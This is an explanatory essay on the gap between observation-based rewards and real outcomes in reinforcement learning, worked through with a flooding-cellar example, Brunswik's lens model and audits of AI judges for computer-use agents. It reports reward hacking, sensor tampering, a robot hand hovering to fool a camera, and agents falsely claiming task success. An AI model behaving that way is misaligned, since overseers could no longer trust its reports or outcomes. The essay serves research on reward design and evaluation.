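# Rewarding states of the world rather than observations of them

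## Why scoring an observation is not the same as scoring an outcome

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) defines the aim as finding the policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) with the highest expected sum of rewards, where later rewards count for less. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function by hand, so developers train a separate reward model on behavior that people have scored or compared, and use its scores as the rewards.

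A reward function can only score the data it receives, which is usually a camera image, a log, a screenshot or a human rater's click. Its designers care about the state of the world that this data should indicate. Taylor et al. (2016) listed this gap among eight research topics, asking how to build systems that pursue goals "defined in terms of the state of the environment" rather than directly in terms of their sensory data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and can earn that reward by closing its eyes.

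### A cellar with two sensors

Suppose groundwater seeps into a cellar and the owner wants the floor dry. An agent controls the pump's speed, the cellar lamp, and a valve that sends the pumped water either up to the street drain or along a floor channel to the back corner, behind some shelves. A float next to the pump intake rises when the water there is more than two centimeters deep, and a fixed camera shows the front part of the floor. Once an hour, a program checks both. The agent gets one point if the float is down and the program finds no water in the picture, and zero otherwise.

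Psychologists of perception distinguish between distal and proximal stimulation, terms that Fritz Heider introduced, according to the biographical account *James Jerome Gibson*. Distal refers to the physical properties of objects, and proximal to the stimulus patterns that those objects provide to the sense organs. Heider's colleague Egon Brunswik built the pair into an account of judgment known as the lens model, though Wolf (2003) traces its basic idea to an essay that Heider published in 1926. *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, describes the modern version, in which a cue is proximal because the judge has direct access to it, and the thing judged is distal because the judge has to infer it. In the cellar, the float's position and the camera picture are proximal cues, and whether the floor is dry is the distal state.

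"Distal" here means distant in the causal chain, though it is easily misread as "later" or "long-term". Heider (1939), in *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories*, explains that what matters to an organism lies at a distance from its sense organs and muscles, in Brunswik's words "backward (in cognition), or forward (in action)". A reward function that scores a picture is in the perceiver's position, so the distal state lies backward, among the causes of the picture. For the pump, the same dry floor lies forward, as an effect of pumping. The state of the floor at three o'clock is distal to a picture taken at three o'clock. Whether the joists rot over the next ten years is a separate question about a later consequence of the damp.

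### Many states, one observation

The state of the cellar, *s*, includes the water, the lamp and the float. The reward function receives only an observation, *o* = *O*(*s*), where *O* is the observation function. The owner would like to give a reward *R*(*s*), one point for each hour with a dry floor, but the program can only give *R*(*o*), which equals *R*(*O*(*s*)).

| Condition of the cellar | Float | Picture | *R*(*s*) | *R*(*o*) |
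|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, lamp on | down | dry floor | 1 | 1 |
| Water in the back corner only, lamp on | down | dry floor | 0 | 1 |
| One centimeter of water everywhere, lamp on | down | water | 0 | 0 |
| Dry floor, lamp off | down | black | 1 | 1 |
| One centimeter of water everywhere, lamp off | down | black | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows yield the same observation even though they differ in the one respect the owner cares about. The same is true of the last two. Whenever *O*(*s*₁) = *O*(*s*₂), any reward on observations must give both states the same score, so if the states deserve different scores, the reward is wrong about at least one of them. A better image classifier does not help, because the two pictures are identical. This problem is called partial observability, meaning that the observation does not determine which state the world is in. Kaufmann and colleagues describe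 the same ambiguity in human judgment, where an effect may have several possible causes and the judge sees only the effect.

A reward that is right on average can still be wrong in every hour. Suppose the float is down and the picture shows a dry floor in 90 hours out of 100, and the floor is really dry in 81 of those 90. A reward of 1 is too high in the other nine hours. A reward of 0.9 has the correct mean, but it is 0.1 too low in each of the 81 dry hours and 0.9 too high in each of the nine wet ones. That mean also depends on how the agent runs the pump. If the agent starts sending the water to the back corner, the floor may be dry in only 20 out of 90 hours with the same picture.

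### Turner's argument

Alex Turner drew a stronger conclusion in a 2019 essay, *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*. He supposes the designer has a perfect judge, a function that takes any image from the agent's camera and returns the rating that a moral and intelligent person would give it after long reflection. Then he asks how that person should rate an all-black image. There is no good answer, because the rating depends on what else is going on. In the cellar, the picture could be black whether the floor is dry or wet, and thinking about it for longer would not help the person tell which.

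Turner argues that if the designer gives up on grading pictures truthfully and chooses whatever scores lead to good behavior, the right scores depend on the environment's dynamics, meaning how the world changes as the agent acts. In his example, a reward for blue pixels could favor looking at blue objects or staring forever at a solid blue image, depending on whether the agent has any way to produce the image. In another example, from a summary in the comments under the essay, someone wants all the blue blocks in a room gathered together and rewards an agent for blue in view. That may work for an agent that can only carry blocks, but it stops working once the agent has a brush and blue paint. The cellar's valve plays the same role as the brush. If it is welded open toward the street, the hourly point mostly rewards getting water out of the house, but if it can move, the same reward function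 gives just as much reward for moving water behind the shelves. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes, from a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning, that one cannot analyze a reward function without the environment around it.

Turner limited his claim to a farsighted agent that can work out the best policy, sees only part of its world, and receives a reward based only on the current observation. He thought the claim would extend to rewards based on the last few observations, so long as the window is not enormous, and he expected the problem to ease where observations are rich. The problem disappears when the agent can observe everything. He noted a theorem guaranteeing that, in a deterministic world with finitely many states, some reward on single states has a desirable policy as its only optimal one. He also exempted methods that score whole stretches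 of behavior, such as learning from human preferences, in which people compare video clips.

That last exemption needs care. A longer record carries more information. The owner of the cellar could compare the valve positions and the volumes pumped with the rainfall and work out where the water went. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that some reward on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that it often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody could use it. The best-known case of an agent fooling a camera, however, comes from the method Turner exempts. Dharna and colleagues describe people comparing clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The clips all came from one viewpoint, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers fixed the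 problem by adding visual depth cues, which changed the observation.

Turner no longer endorses the essay because it treats a reward function as a specification of the agent's goal. He now regards that as a misconception about training, since reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming what the system pursues. Much of the argument still holds. The black image cannot be graded whatever the agent pursues, and the reward and the environment together still determine which policy would collect the most points. But we can no longer assume that training will produce that policy.

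### Three ways for the reward to go wrong

An agent can score well in a wet cellar for quite different reasons, and the repairs differ too.

*Misspecification* means that the reward values the wrong states or events. Suppose the owner had rewarded the agent for every centimeter by which the water level falls. The agent could let the floor flood, pump it out, and let it flood again. Perfect sensors would not help, because the reward would be wrong even if everyone could see the true state. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small test of this kind. It is a boat race on a grid in which the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much as sailing the course. They modeled the race on the video game CoastRunners, in which an agent circled a lagoon knocking over the same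 three targets and scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

In *cue substitution*, the agent produces the rewarded cue without achieving the intended outcome. For example, the agent turns the valve and pumps the water into the back corner, where neither the float nor the camera can detect it. The owner chose the right goal, the float still measures depth at the intake, and the camera still shows the front of the floor.

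*Sensor tampering* changes the relation between the world and the observations. Suppose that at full speed the pump's suction pins the float against the intake grille, so that it stays down at any depth. If the lamp is also off, the agent will keep earning a point an hour even if the cellar fills to the stairs. Leike and colleagues have a gridworld for this too, in which an agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. Every plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at each step. One cell contains a bucket, and with the bucket over its head the agent observes only watered tomatoes. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, counted the plants actually watered. Across the test suite, the two learning algorithms they tried became quite good at earning the visible reward, but they did badly on the hidden score in the environments where it differed from the reward.

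Substitution can be hard to distinguish from tampering. If *s* covers everything in the cellar, including a photograph taped over the lens, then *O* never changes, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines tampering by the relation between the observation and the features of the world that matter to the task, such as the wetness of the floor. Some variation in that relation is harmless, since it shifts every time an agent with a camera turns its head. An agent tampers when it pushes the relation outside the range that the designers intended. So whether switching off the lamp counts as tampering depends on whether the owner meant the lamp to go off at night. The robot hand moved in a way it was free to move and left the camera alone, so substitution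 is the more natural label, but a designer who had required a clear view of the object could call it tampering. The paper treats separately the problem of an agent rewriting the reward function itself, which it can do without any sensor.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* does not divide the field this way. It describes an agent whose human observer presses a button on seeing an apricot on a plate. The agent may make fake apricots or seize the button, and Arbital treats both as one problem because in each case training rewards a percept, whether or not there is an apricot. That diagnosis seems right, but the finer division is more useful to someone who has to fix a reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) holds that a better reward model can in principle solve what it calls reward gaming, while tampering may call for stronger protection of the software and hardware that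 compute the reward. A better model could help with the agent that floods the cellar in order to drain it, but not with the water in the back corner. Any model given the same float reading and the same picture will make the same mistake there, so the owner needs a second camera.

### What current reward models score

For chat systems, the observation is the text of a reply. The reward model scores that text, which doesn't show whether the advice in it works when somebody follows it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports a different failure, in which language models often produce text that scores very highly on the learned reward but badly with human raters. The raters saw the same text, so the failure is due to a flaw in the reward model rather than missing information. The raters also judge the reply, not the result of following its advice.

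Robot reward models score camera footage. Lee and colleagues' models take an instruction and a video of a whole episode, then return a progress score from 1 to 5. The models in *Large Reward Models* (2026) generate rewards frame by frame. According to *CriticHack* (2026), developers increasingly use such models to fine-tune robot policies.

In computer use, where an agent operates ordinary software by clicking and typing, the usual observation is a screenshot. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that judge these agents, gives the models one screenshot per step and describes purely visual input as current practice. The judge in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) gets the task and the last five screenshots, and its yes-or-no verdict becomes the training reward. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the symbol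 *s*, for state, to mean the screenshot. This notation can hide the difference between state and observation, because it leaves no symbol for the underlying files and settings.

Those files and settings are often what the user asked about. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent told to turn on Do Not Disturb on an Ubuntu computer. The screenshots did not show whether the switch was on, and a second agent had to open the system menu to establish that the task had failed. A judge can also score a success as a failure. In a case from *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), the task was to put a video player into fullscreen mode. The judge detected playback controls on the screen, treated them as proof of an ordinary window and gave a reward of 0 without comparing the window's size with the screen's.

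Some evaluators avoid screenshots. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes scripts that read the state of the application or its backend directly, though each task needs its own checking logic. This removes the ambiguity of screenshots, but the check can still be misspecified. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports that on one existing computer-use benchmark, people re-examined every run on which the rule-based check and a model judge had disagreed. They did not know which verdict came from the model, and they agreed with the model more often. A likely reason is that a script with full access to the right file can still reject a correct solution that its author did not foresee.

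## How perceivers recover objects from unreliable cues

A small box nearby and a large one farther away can cast images of the same size on the retina, just as they can on a camera's sensor, so the image alone does not determine the size of the box. People nevertheless judge sizes well in daily life. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) presents a theory of how they do this and a way to measure how well they do it.

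### From the object to the cues and back

The distance to a tree across a field affects many cues at once, such as the size of its image, how high its base appears in the field of view, how many things lie between it and the viewer, and the small difference between the images in the two eyes. Other causes affect the same cues. Rising ground makes the base of the tree appear higher, and a short tree casts a small image even when it is close. No single cue is enough to determine the distance, so the perceiver has to combine them into one estimate.

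Brunswik compared this pattern to light that scatters from a source, passes through a convex lens and comes together again at a second point. Wolf (2005) quotes the passage in *Brunswik's original lens model*. Brunswik expected the two end points, the object and the perceiver's estimate of it, to be highly correlated, even though either might correlate only weakly with any single cue. The correlation between the object and the estimate is called the perceiver's *achievement*.

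*Ecological validity* is the correlation between a cue and the distal state in a given environment. Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student whose early results Brunswik reports, estimated it for several distance cues. He picked random points in pictures from a popular magazine and compared their position and brightness with the real distance of what they showed. Height in the picture correlated with distance at about 0.6, the number of items between two objects at about 0.4, and brightness at about 0.2. Brunswik called these values provisional. Seidner had only 75 instances from 12 pictures for each cue, and he had to reconstruct the distances from the pictures themselves.

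A cue's ecological validity depends on the environment and can change sign. For example, an object's height in the picture increases with distance across a level field but decreases with distance for lamps along a corridor ceiling.

Brunswik used *utilization* to mean how strongly a perceiver's estimates follow a cue, as distinct from the cue's validity. He held that in a well-adjusted organism, cues should rank in the same order by utilization as by validity. People do not always use cues this way. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a 1954 study in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. Some clinicians relied on invalid cues, and others neglected valid ones. A reward model can likewise misuse good footage, and the lens model equation helps distinguish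 that error from a weakness in the footage itself.

Many psychologists now use "ecological validity" to mean something other than what Brunswik meant. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace how it became a label for experiments that resemble the "real world" and should produce results that hold there. They consider the newer concept ill-formed. *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"* attributes the change to the psychologist Martin Orne and defends both uses, on the grounds that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. The two can still differ. A test of computer-use agents that runs on ordinary office software would be ecologically valid in the later sense, but its screenshots would have low ecological validity in Brunswik's sense if they rarely showed whether the agent had saved a setting.

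### Swapping one cue for another

When clouds hide the sun, pigeons can navigate by the earth's magnetic field. Adelman, Dhami and Kaufmann use this example in *Vicarious Mediation and Vicarious Functioning*, and it helps to separate the two ideas in the title. *Vicarious mediation* is a property of the environment, which here provides the same information about direction through two cues, the sun and the magnetic field. *Vicarious functioning* is what the pigeon does when it switches from one cue to the other. A bird with no magnetic sense could get lost in the same environment because it couldn't make that switch.

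The cellar has some vicarious mediation, since a deep flood affects both the float and the picture. The owner's program uses this poorly because it accepts a black picture. A program with vicarious functioning would treat the black picture as a missing cue and use one that works in the dark, such as a moisture strip on the floor. This is unrelated to cue substitution, which the scored agent does.

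Cues that can replace one another do not necessarily add evidence. Adelman and colleagues point out that if two cues correlate perfectly, a judge needs only one. Two cameras side by side would protect the owner if one broke, but neither would show the back corner.

### One student and 93 sizes

The best-studied success of this kind is *size constancy*, the ability to perceive an object's size as stable while its retinal image changes with distance. Holway and Boring (1941) tested it with lit discs at distances from 10 to 120 feet. They made the farther discs larger, so that every disc covered one degree of the visual field, and had observers match each one with an adjustable disc 10 feet away. Observers who matched the retinal image would set the adjustable disc to about 2 inches across every time, while those who matched the real size would choose sizes from about 2 to 25 inches. With ordinary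 viewing, observers came close to the real size, but their matches moved toward the retinal image as Holway and Boring removed distance cues.

That experiment shows that constancy depends on the cues, but not how well it works over the sizes and distances people actually encounter. Brunswik therefore sampled sizes and distances from daily life. A recorder stopped a university student during her daily routine, and each time the student wrote down estimates for whatever extent she had been attending to most: its real size, its size as a painter would have to draw it, and its distance. The recorder then measured everything. They collected 174 situations, and Brunswik analyzed the 93 in which the extent lay at right angles to the student's line of sight.

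He computed the correlations from the logarithms of the sizes. The last row of the table gives the range that the other two rows imply, since any two of the correlations among three quantities limit the third.

| Correlation between | All 93 situations | The 59 with sizes over 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Object size and retinal size | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Object size and her judgment of it | 0.99 | 0.95 |
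| Retinal size and her judgment of object size | roughly 0.6 to 0.8 | below 0.5 |

The second column is more informative. Among the larger objects, retinal size was nearly useless as a guide to real size, yet her judgments still followed real size closely. She did worse when she tried to judge the proximal image on her retina instead of the distal object, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.85 and errors as large as tenfold.

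The study had only one main subject, a student, although the recorder made independent estimates that were about as accurate. The student must also have known the usual size of many of the things she looked at. Brunswik argued that her performance was at least partly perceptual, but his figures cannot show how much of it depended on memory.

The 0.99 correlation also needs careful interpretation because the largest extent was about 100,000 times the smallest, and over such a range even big errors hardly lower a correlation. Brunswik noted that some of her estimates were off by a factor of three or four. Someone who judged water depth with errors that large would still get a high correlation on a sample running from puddles to reservoirs, but could not reliably tell one centimeter of water in a cellar from two.

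### Weighting cues by their reliability

Ernst (2006) names two advantages of redundant cues. One can replace another that is missing or degraded, and the combined estimate can be more reliable than any of the estimates that go into it. The second advantage depends on the weights. Suppose one cue gives the estimate Ŝ₁ with error variance σ₁², and another gives Ŝ₂ with error variance σ₂². Assume that both are right on average, that their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, and that the perceiver had no reason to expect one value more than another. The estimate with the lowest variance is then

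Ŝ = *w*₁Ŝ₁ + *w*₂Ŝ₂, where *w*₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and *w*₂ = 1 − *w*₁.

Its variance is σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), which is always smaller than either variance alone.

For example, the cellar's owner might install a pressure gauge whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, and paint a depth scale on the wall for the camera, whose readings have errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters. The variances are 1 and 4, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the gauge reads 5 centimeters and the scale reads 7, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4 centimeters. Its variance is 4/5, so its standard deviation is about 0.89. A plain average would give 6 centimeters with a standard deviation of about 1.12, which is worse than using the gauge alone.

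In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people combine sight and touch this way. Four observers judged the height of a raised bar, on average 55 millimeters tall. They saw the bar as a pattern of dots in depth and felt it between finger and thumb through two devices that simulated the forces of a solid object. The experimenters scattered the dots in depth at four noise levels to make sight less reliable.

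Observers first judged which of two bars was taller using each sense alone. The smallest difference they could reliably detect was about 8.5 percent of the bar's height by touch, 4 percent by sight with a clean display, and 20 percent by sight with the noisiest display. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations of the errors, so the formula predicts how much weight sight should receive when both senses are available. The predicted weight is about 0.82 with the clean display and 0.15 with the noisiest.

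Then the observers saw and felt the bar together, and Ernst and Banks made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimeters. None of the observers noticed the difference. The height they reported as equal to this bar's showed how much weight they gave each sense. The weights and the improvement in precision over either sense alone were both close to the predictions. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so the observers must have set their weights within the one second that each bar was present.

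The formula accounts for little besides random error. A float jammed at zero gives the same reading every hour, so anyone who estimated its variance from repeated readings would give it almost all the weight. The owner therefore has to measure a gauge's errors against the real depth. The gauges' errors also have to be independent, since averaging does not remove an error that both share.

A single combined number can also hide a conflict. Suppose the pressure gauge reads 0 and the painted scale reads 10 centimeters. The formula returns 2 centimeters. Ordinary errors would make the two readings differ by only about 2.2 centimeters (the square root of 1 + 4), so a gap of 10 is a sign that something has broken. Ernst and Banks suggested that the nervous system may discount one source when a conflict is large, but the conflicts in their experiment never exceeded 11 percent. With only two gauges,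 the owner cannot tell from the gap alone which one to discount.

### Gibson's objection

James Gibson rejected the idea that a perceiver has to work backward from ambiguous sensations. According to *Gibson's Ecological View of Psychology*, he came to this view by considering how pilots land. As an aircraft descends, the ground streams outward across the pilot's view, which helps the pilot see the landing point and estimate height and speed. Gibson turned from experiments in which a single still eye looks at a picture to studying observers who move among real things.

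An observer can resolve some ambiguities by moving. A one-meter post at 10 meters and a two-meter post at 20 meters cover almost the same angle, since the ratio of height to distance is 0.1 for both. If the observer walks five meters toward them, the ratios become 0.20 and about 0.13, so the nearer post covers a larger angle. Walking also brings hidden surfaces into view.

Gibson's unpublished note *"Information" in Visual Theory* (1969) distinguishes information in the sensory input from information in the "optic array", the structured light that surrounds an observer. In Mace's summary, perceiving consists of extracting invariants from this array, which are patterns that stay constant while other things change. This requires no image, memory or other mental structure.

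One such pattern is the horizon ratio, which Mace, in *Discussion*, mentions as an example of information in Gibson's sense. On level ground, the horizon crosses every standing object at the height of the observer's eyes. If half of a post rises above the horizon, the observer can tell that the post is twice as tall as their eye level without estimating its distance. Gibson's followers call this *specification*. According to Remez (2016), it requires a causal link from objects and events to the energy that reaches the perceiver, and a pattern in that energy that is invariably specific to them. In the notation of the cellar, states that differ in the relevant property must produce different observations. When this condition holds, a reward based on observations can always be correct.

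Gibson's and Brunswik's followers disagree partly about how often a visual pattern corresponds to the same property of the scene. The horizon ratio gives a wrong height for a post on a hill. Similarly, Brunswik doubted that linear perspective was a fully valid cue, because a flat trapezoid facing the viewer can produce the same converging lines as a road running into the distance. A Gibsonian can answer that the viewer could detect the trapezoid by taking a few steps to the side. Brunswik's followers can reply that the change in view is another cue, though an unusually good one. The remaining disagreement, over whether the perceiver makes an inference, matters much more to psychologists than to someone designing a reward.

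In 2003 Kim Vicente, an engineer who studied how people operate complex machinery, tried to join the two programs in a broader ecological psychology. He treated direct perception as a description of settings where the available information specifies the distal property, and the lens model as a description of settings where the perceiver has only fallible cues. This seems the more useful way to think about a reward, because its designer can often move from fallible cues toward information that specifies the property. For instance, a meter on the pipe to the street drain would record how much water had left the house.

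### What carries over to rewards

The designer of a reward can rely on several cues, as perceivers do, provided that the cues fail for different reasons and the program detects when one is missing. The designer can also let the evaluator look around, as a moving observer does. The evaluator that opened Ubuntu's system menu to check the Do Not Disturb switch was doing this, and the owner of the cellar could do it by mounting the camera on a rail that reaches behind the shelves. However, if the agent being scored controls the camera, it can point it away from the water.

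Brunswik's sampling method, which he called *representative design*, also applies to reward models. Hammond (1998) gives its basic rule in *Representative Design*, that observers may generalize only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Brunswik complained that psychologists applied this rule to the people they tested but forgot it for everything else. In one study of whether people can judge intelligence from photographs, 63 judges rated only 12 children. He also cites a newspaper story in which a crowd had only two men to judge, a railroad president and a criminal, and tried to tell which was which. A reward model trained on thousands of raters' opinions about a few kinds of situation has the same weakness.

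Ignoring the rule can have practical consequences. During the Second World War, military medical examiners tested inductees' depth perception by having them line up rods in a setting with almost no distance cues except the difference between the two eyes' views. Brunswik reports that the results had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers landed airplanes. The test measured the use of only one of the many cues available to a pilot during landing.

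For the cellar, representative sampling means checking the float and the picture against the real floor in wet and dry months, by day and at night, and with the valve in each position. *Keep it real* (2020) explains that a sample should preserve how the variables in an environment are distributed and how they vary together. If the lamp is usually off during storms, a test that varies lamp and weather independently will give a wrong estimate of how well the camera works in practice.

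Few researchers have used the method, even among those who admire it. Dhami and Mumpower cite a review that found it rare in studies of human judgment, and they note that it is hard to decide which population of situations to sample. This is even harder for a reward, because training changes the population. Once the agent has learned to use the valve, it spends its time in situations that rarely occurred when the owner tested the sensors.

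This exposes an assumption behind most research on perception, that usually nothing has selected the objects around us to mislead us. They sometimes produce misleading cues, but a tree, for example, doesn't grow so as to look farther away than it is, so a cue that worked yesterday will probably work today. Exceptions include camouflage and deceit between people, and Wolf mentions that cues can be artificially produced. But the student in Brunswik's study was judging ordinary extents, and the bars in the touch experiment gave conflicting cues only because two experimenters had arranged it.

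Brunswik's book includes a small example of cues produced for a viewer. Judgments of intelligence from 46 photographs had a correlation of between zero and 0.1 with measured intelligence. In another study, judgments of emotion from photographs reached a correlation of 0.92, but the photographs showed an actor striking poses. Brunswik attributed the high figure partly to convention in the poses. The judges could tell which emotion the actor meant to show, but their accuracy is no evidence that the actor felt it.

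Training by reward favors whatever behavior produces the cue. Suppose one cellar in a thousand is wet in a way that neither the float nor the camera reveals. An inspector who visits cellars at random will be fooled about once in a thousand visits. An agent that gets a point for each hour in such a cellar, and finds a cellar like this easier to produce than a dry one, can produce it every hour, so the accuracy the owner measured before training applies only to the inspector's visits.

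## Measuring how well a reward model tracks the outcome

Brunswik's recorder followed a student through her day and measured everything she had judged. A developer can similarly audit a reward model before training starts by collecting its scores for a sample of situations and measuring the actual outcome in each. The correlation between the scores and the outcomes is called the model's achievement. If it is low, two regressions help locate the fault.

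### The audit, step by step

Suppose the owner of the cellar has replaced the hourly program with a reward model. The model takes the camera picture and the reading from a moisture strip behind the shelves, and returns a dryness score from 0 to 100.

1. The owner samples representative cases by picking hours at random while the agent runs the pump.
2. In each sampled hour, someone walks through the whole cellar and measures how much of the floor is dry. A second look at the same picture would not be independent, because it would share the camera's blind spot.
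3. The owner lists the cues, such as how dry the front floor looks in the picture and what the strip reads. The list should also include features that ought not to matter, such as the brightness of the picture.
4. A regression of the measured dryness on the cues finds the weights that best predict the outcome.
5. A second regression, on the same cues, finds the weights that best predict the reward model's scores.
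6. The owner compares the two sets of weights and the predictions they give.

### The lens model equation

The lens model equation combines these results. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, trace it to a group of papers from 1964:

achievement = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ, which psychologists call environmental predictability, is the correlation between the outcome and its best linear prediction from the cues. *R*ₛ, which they call consistency, is the same correlation for the scores. *G*, the matching index, is the correlation between the two predictions. *C* is the correlation between the residuals, the parts of the outcome and the scores that the two regressions do not explain.

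The equation follows from the fact that least-squares residuals do not correlate with the cues. They therefore do not correlate with either prediction, so the covariance of outcome and score is the covariance of the predictions plus the covariance of the residuals. If the outcome and the score both have a variance of one, the predictions have standard deviations *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ, and the residuals have standard deviations √(1 − *R*ₑ²) and √(1 − *R*ₛ²). Multiplying each pair of standard deviations by the corresponding correlation gives the two terms of the formula.

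Suppose the picture and the strip in the cellar example are uncorrelated. The picture correlates at 0.72 with the true dryness and the strip at 0.54. These are their ecological validities, and together they give *R*ₑ = √(0.72² + 0.54²) = 0.90. The reward model's score correlates at 0.95 with the picture and at zero with the strip, so *R*ₛ = 0.95. Because its predictions depend only on the picture, *G* is the picture's correlation with the best prediction of the outcome, which is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. If *C* = 0, achievement is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.68.

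Weighting the existing cues correctly would improve achievement most, raising it to 0.86 if nothing else changed. Perfect sensors alone would raise it to 0.76, and perfect consistency alone would raise it to 0.72. The owner should therefore train the model to use the strip before buying another camera.

| Low term | Likely fault | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| *R*ₑ | The listed cues contain too little information about the outcome | Add a sensor, or move one |
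| *G* | The reward model gives the cues the wrong weights | Retrain it on cases where the cues disagree |
| *R*ₛ | The score is noisy, or it depends on something that is not on the list | Score identical inputs twice, then look for a missing cue |

A positive *C* means the reward model captures something valid that the regressions don't, but a *C* near zero is not a fault. In this example, *C* could add at most 0.14, because the regressions already explain most of both quantities.

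A constant error does not change a correlation. If every score were 20 points too high, achievement would still be 0.68, but a rule that rewards the agent for any score above 70 would reward it for many wet floors. For a judge that passes or fails each case, the owner also needs two separate rates, the share of true successes it accepts and the share of failures it catches.

### Results for human judges, and what helps them

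Psychologists have measured these terms in people for decades. An earlier version of a paper by Karelaia and Hogarth covered 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with an average of 19 people per task and 88 judgments per person. Mean achievement was 0.55, the means of *R*ₑ, *R*ₛ and *G* were all close to 0.80, and the mean of *C* was 0.05. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

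Across the tasks, achievement correlated at 0.77 with matching but at only 0.40 with environmental predictability. People who judged badly often had adequate cues but weighted them poorly. Matching also fell as the number of cues rose, from 0.88 with two or three to 0.71 with more than three. A reward model that reads a long run by a computer-use agent has far more than three cues.

Many of these people had practiced the task with feedback. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left out studies with feedback and found a mean achievement of 0.39 in the remaining 31. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the figure to 0.45. The correction matters for step 2 of the audit because a noisy measurement of the outcome makes a good judge look worse than it is.

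Feedback does not always help. Karelaia and Hogarth compared telling people the right answer after each case, telling them how they had weighted the cues, and telling them how the cues actually relate to the outcome. Only the last was reliably associated with larger gains in matching and consistency. This suggests that a developer who trains human raters should explain which cues are valid, as well as marking each verdict right or wrong.

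*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) applies a similar method to language models. Weller and Barkett described 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights by 45 yes-or-no features and estimated how much weight the court gave each feature. They did the same for ten language models deciding the same cases, then compared each model's weights with the court's by cosine similarity, which equals *G* when the features are standardized and uncorrelated. The similarities ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. When they told each model which features the court treated as strong or weak indicators, three models improved significantly, and the worst of them rose to about 0.70.

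The same help did little on a set of consumer credit decisions, where no model got above 0.21. Weller and Barkett attribute this partly to the models' tendency to avoid giving weight to protected attributes such as sex. A closer match would not necessarily have been better, since the bank's past decisions may have been discriminatory and are themselves another judge's opinions rather than outcomes. The credit cases also show that judges with similar accuracy can decide very differently. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 percent of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent, yet both were right about half the time.

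### AI judges of computer-use agents

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of the AI judges that supply rewards for computer use. Agents from four model families carried out tasks on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and the researchers kept 1,019 runs of up to 100 steps. Three people independently labeled each run after reading every screenshot, action and written thought. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers agreed on a verdict. The work took about 800 hours. In the end, 43 percent of the runs were labeled successes.

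These labels only partly meet the second step of the audit. The annotators saw more than the judges did, but they worked from the record of the run, not the computer itself. If the record never showed whether a setting had changed, their label could be wrong too. The test therefore mainly measures whether a judge reads a record as well as careful people do.

Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026. Each judge received the last five screenshots of a run, along with the agent's thoughts and actions, and judged the run a success or failure. They also picked out 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. About 70 percent of these hard runs were failures.

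| Judge | Accuracy, all runs (%) | Accuracy, hard runs (%) | Hard successes accepted (%) | Hard failures caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 1.5 |
| A rule that always answers "failure" | 57 | 69.7 | 0 | 100 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best judge on the hard runs, but it was no more accurate on them than a rule that fails every run. That comparison understates its usefulness, since a rule that never gives a reward would be useless for training. The average judge got 52 percent of the hard runs right. The researchers chose these runs for their difficulty, so the figures do not show the error rate to expect in ordinary use.

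Judges wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes, though for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. Accepting an incomplete task was every judge's most common mistake and made up two-thirds of all errors. In many of the hard cases, the agent claimed in its closing message to have succeeded when it had not.

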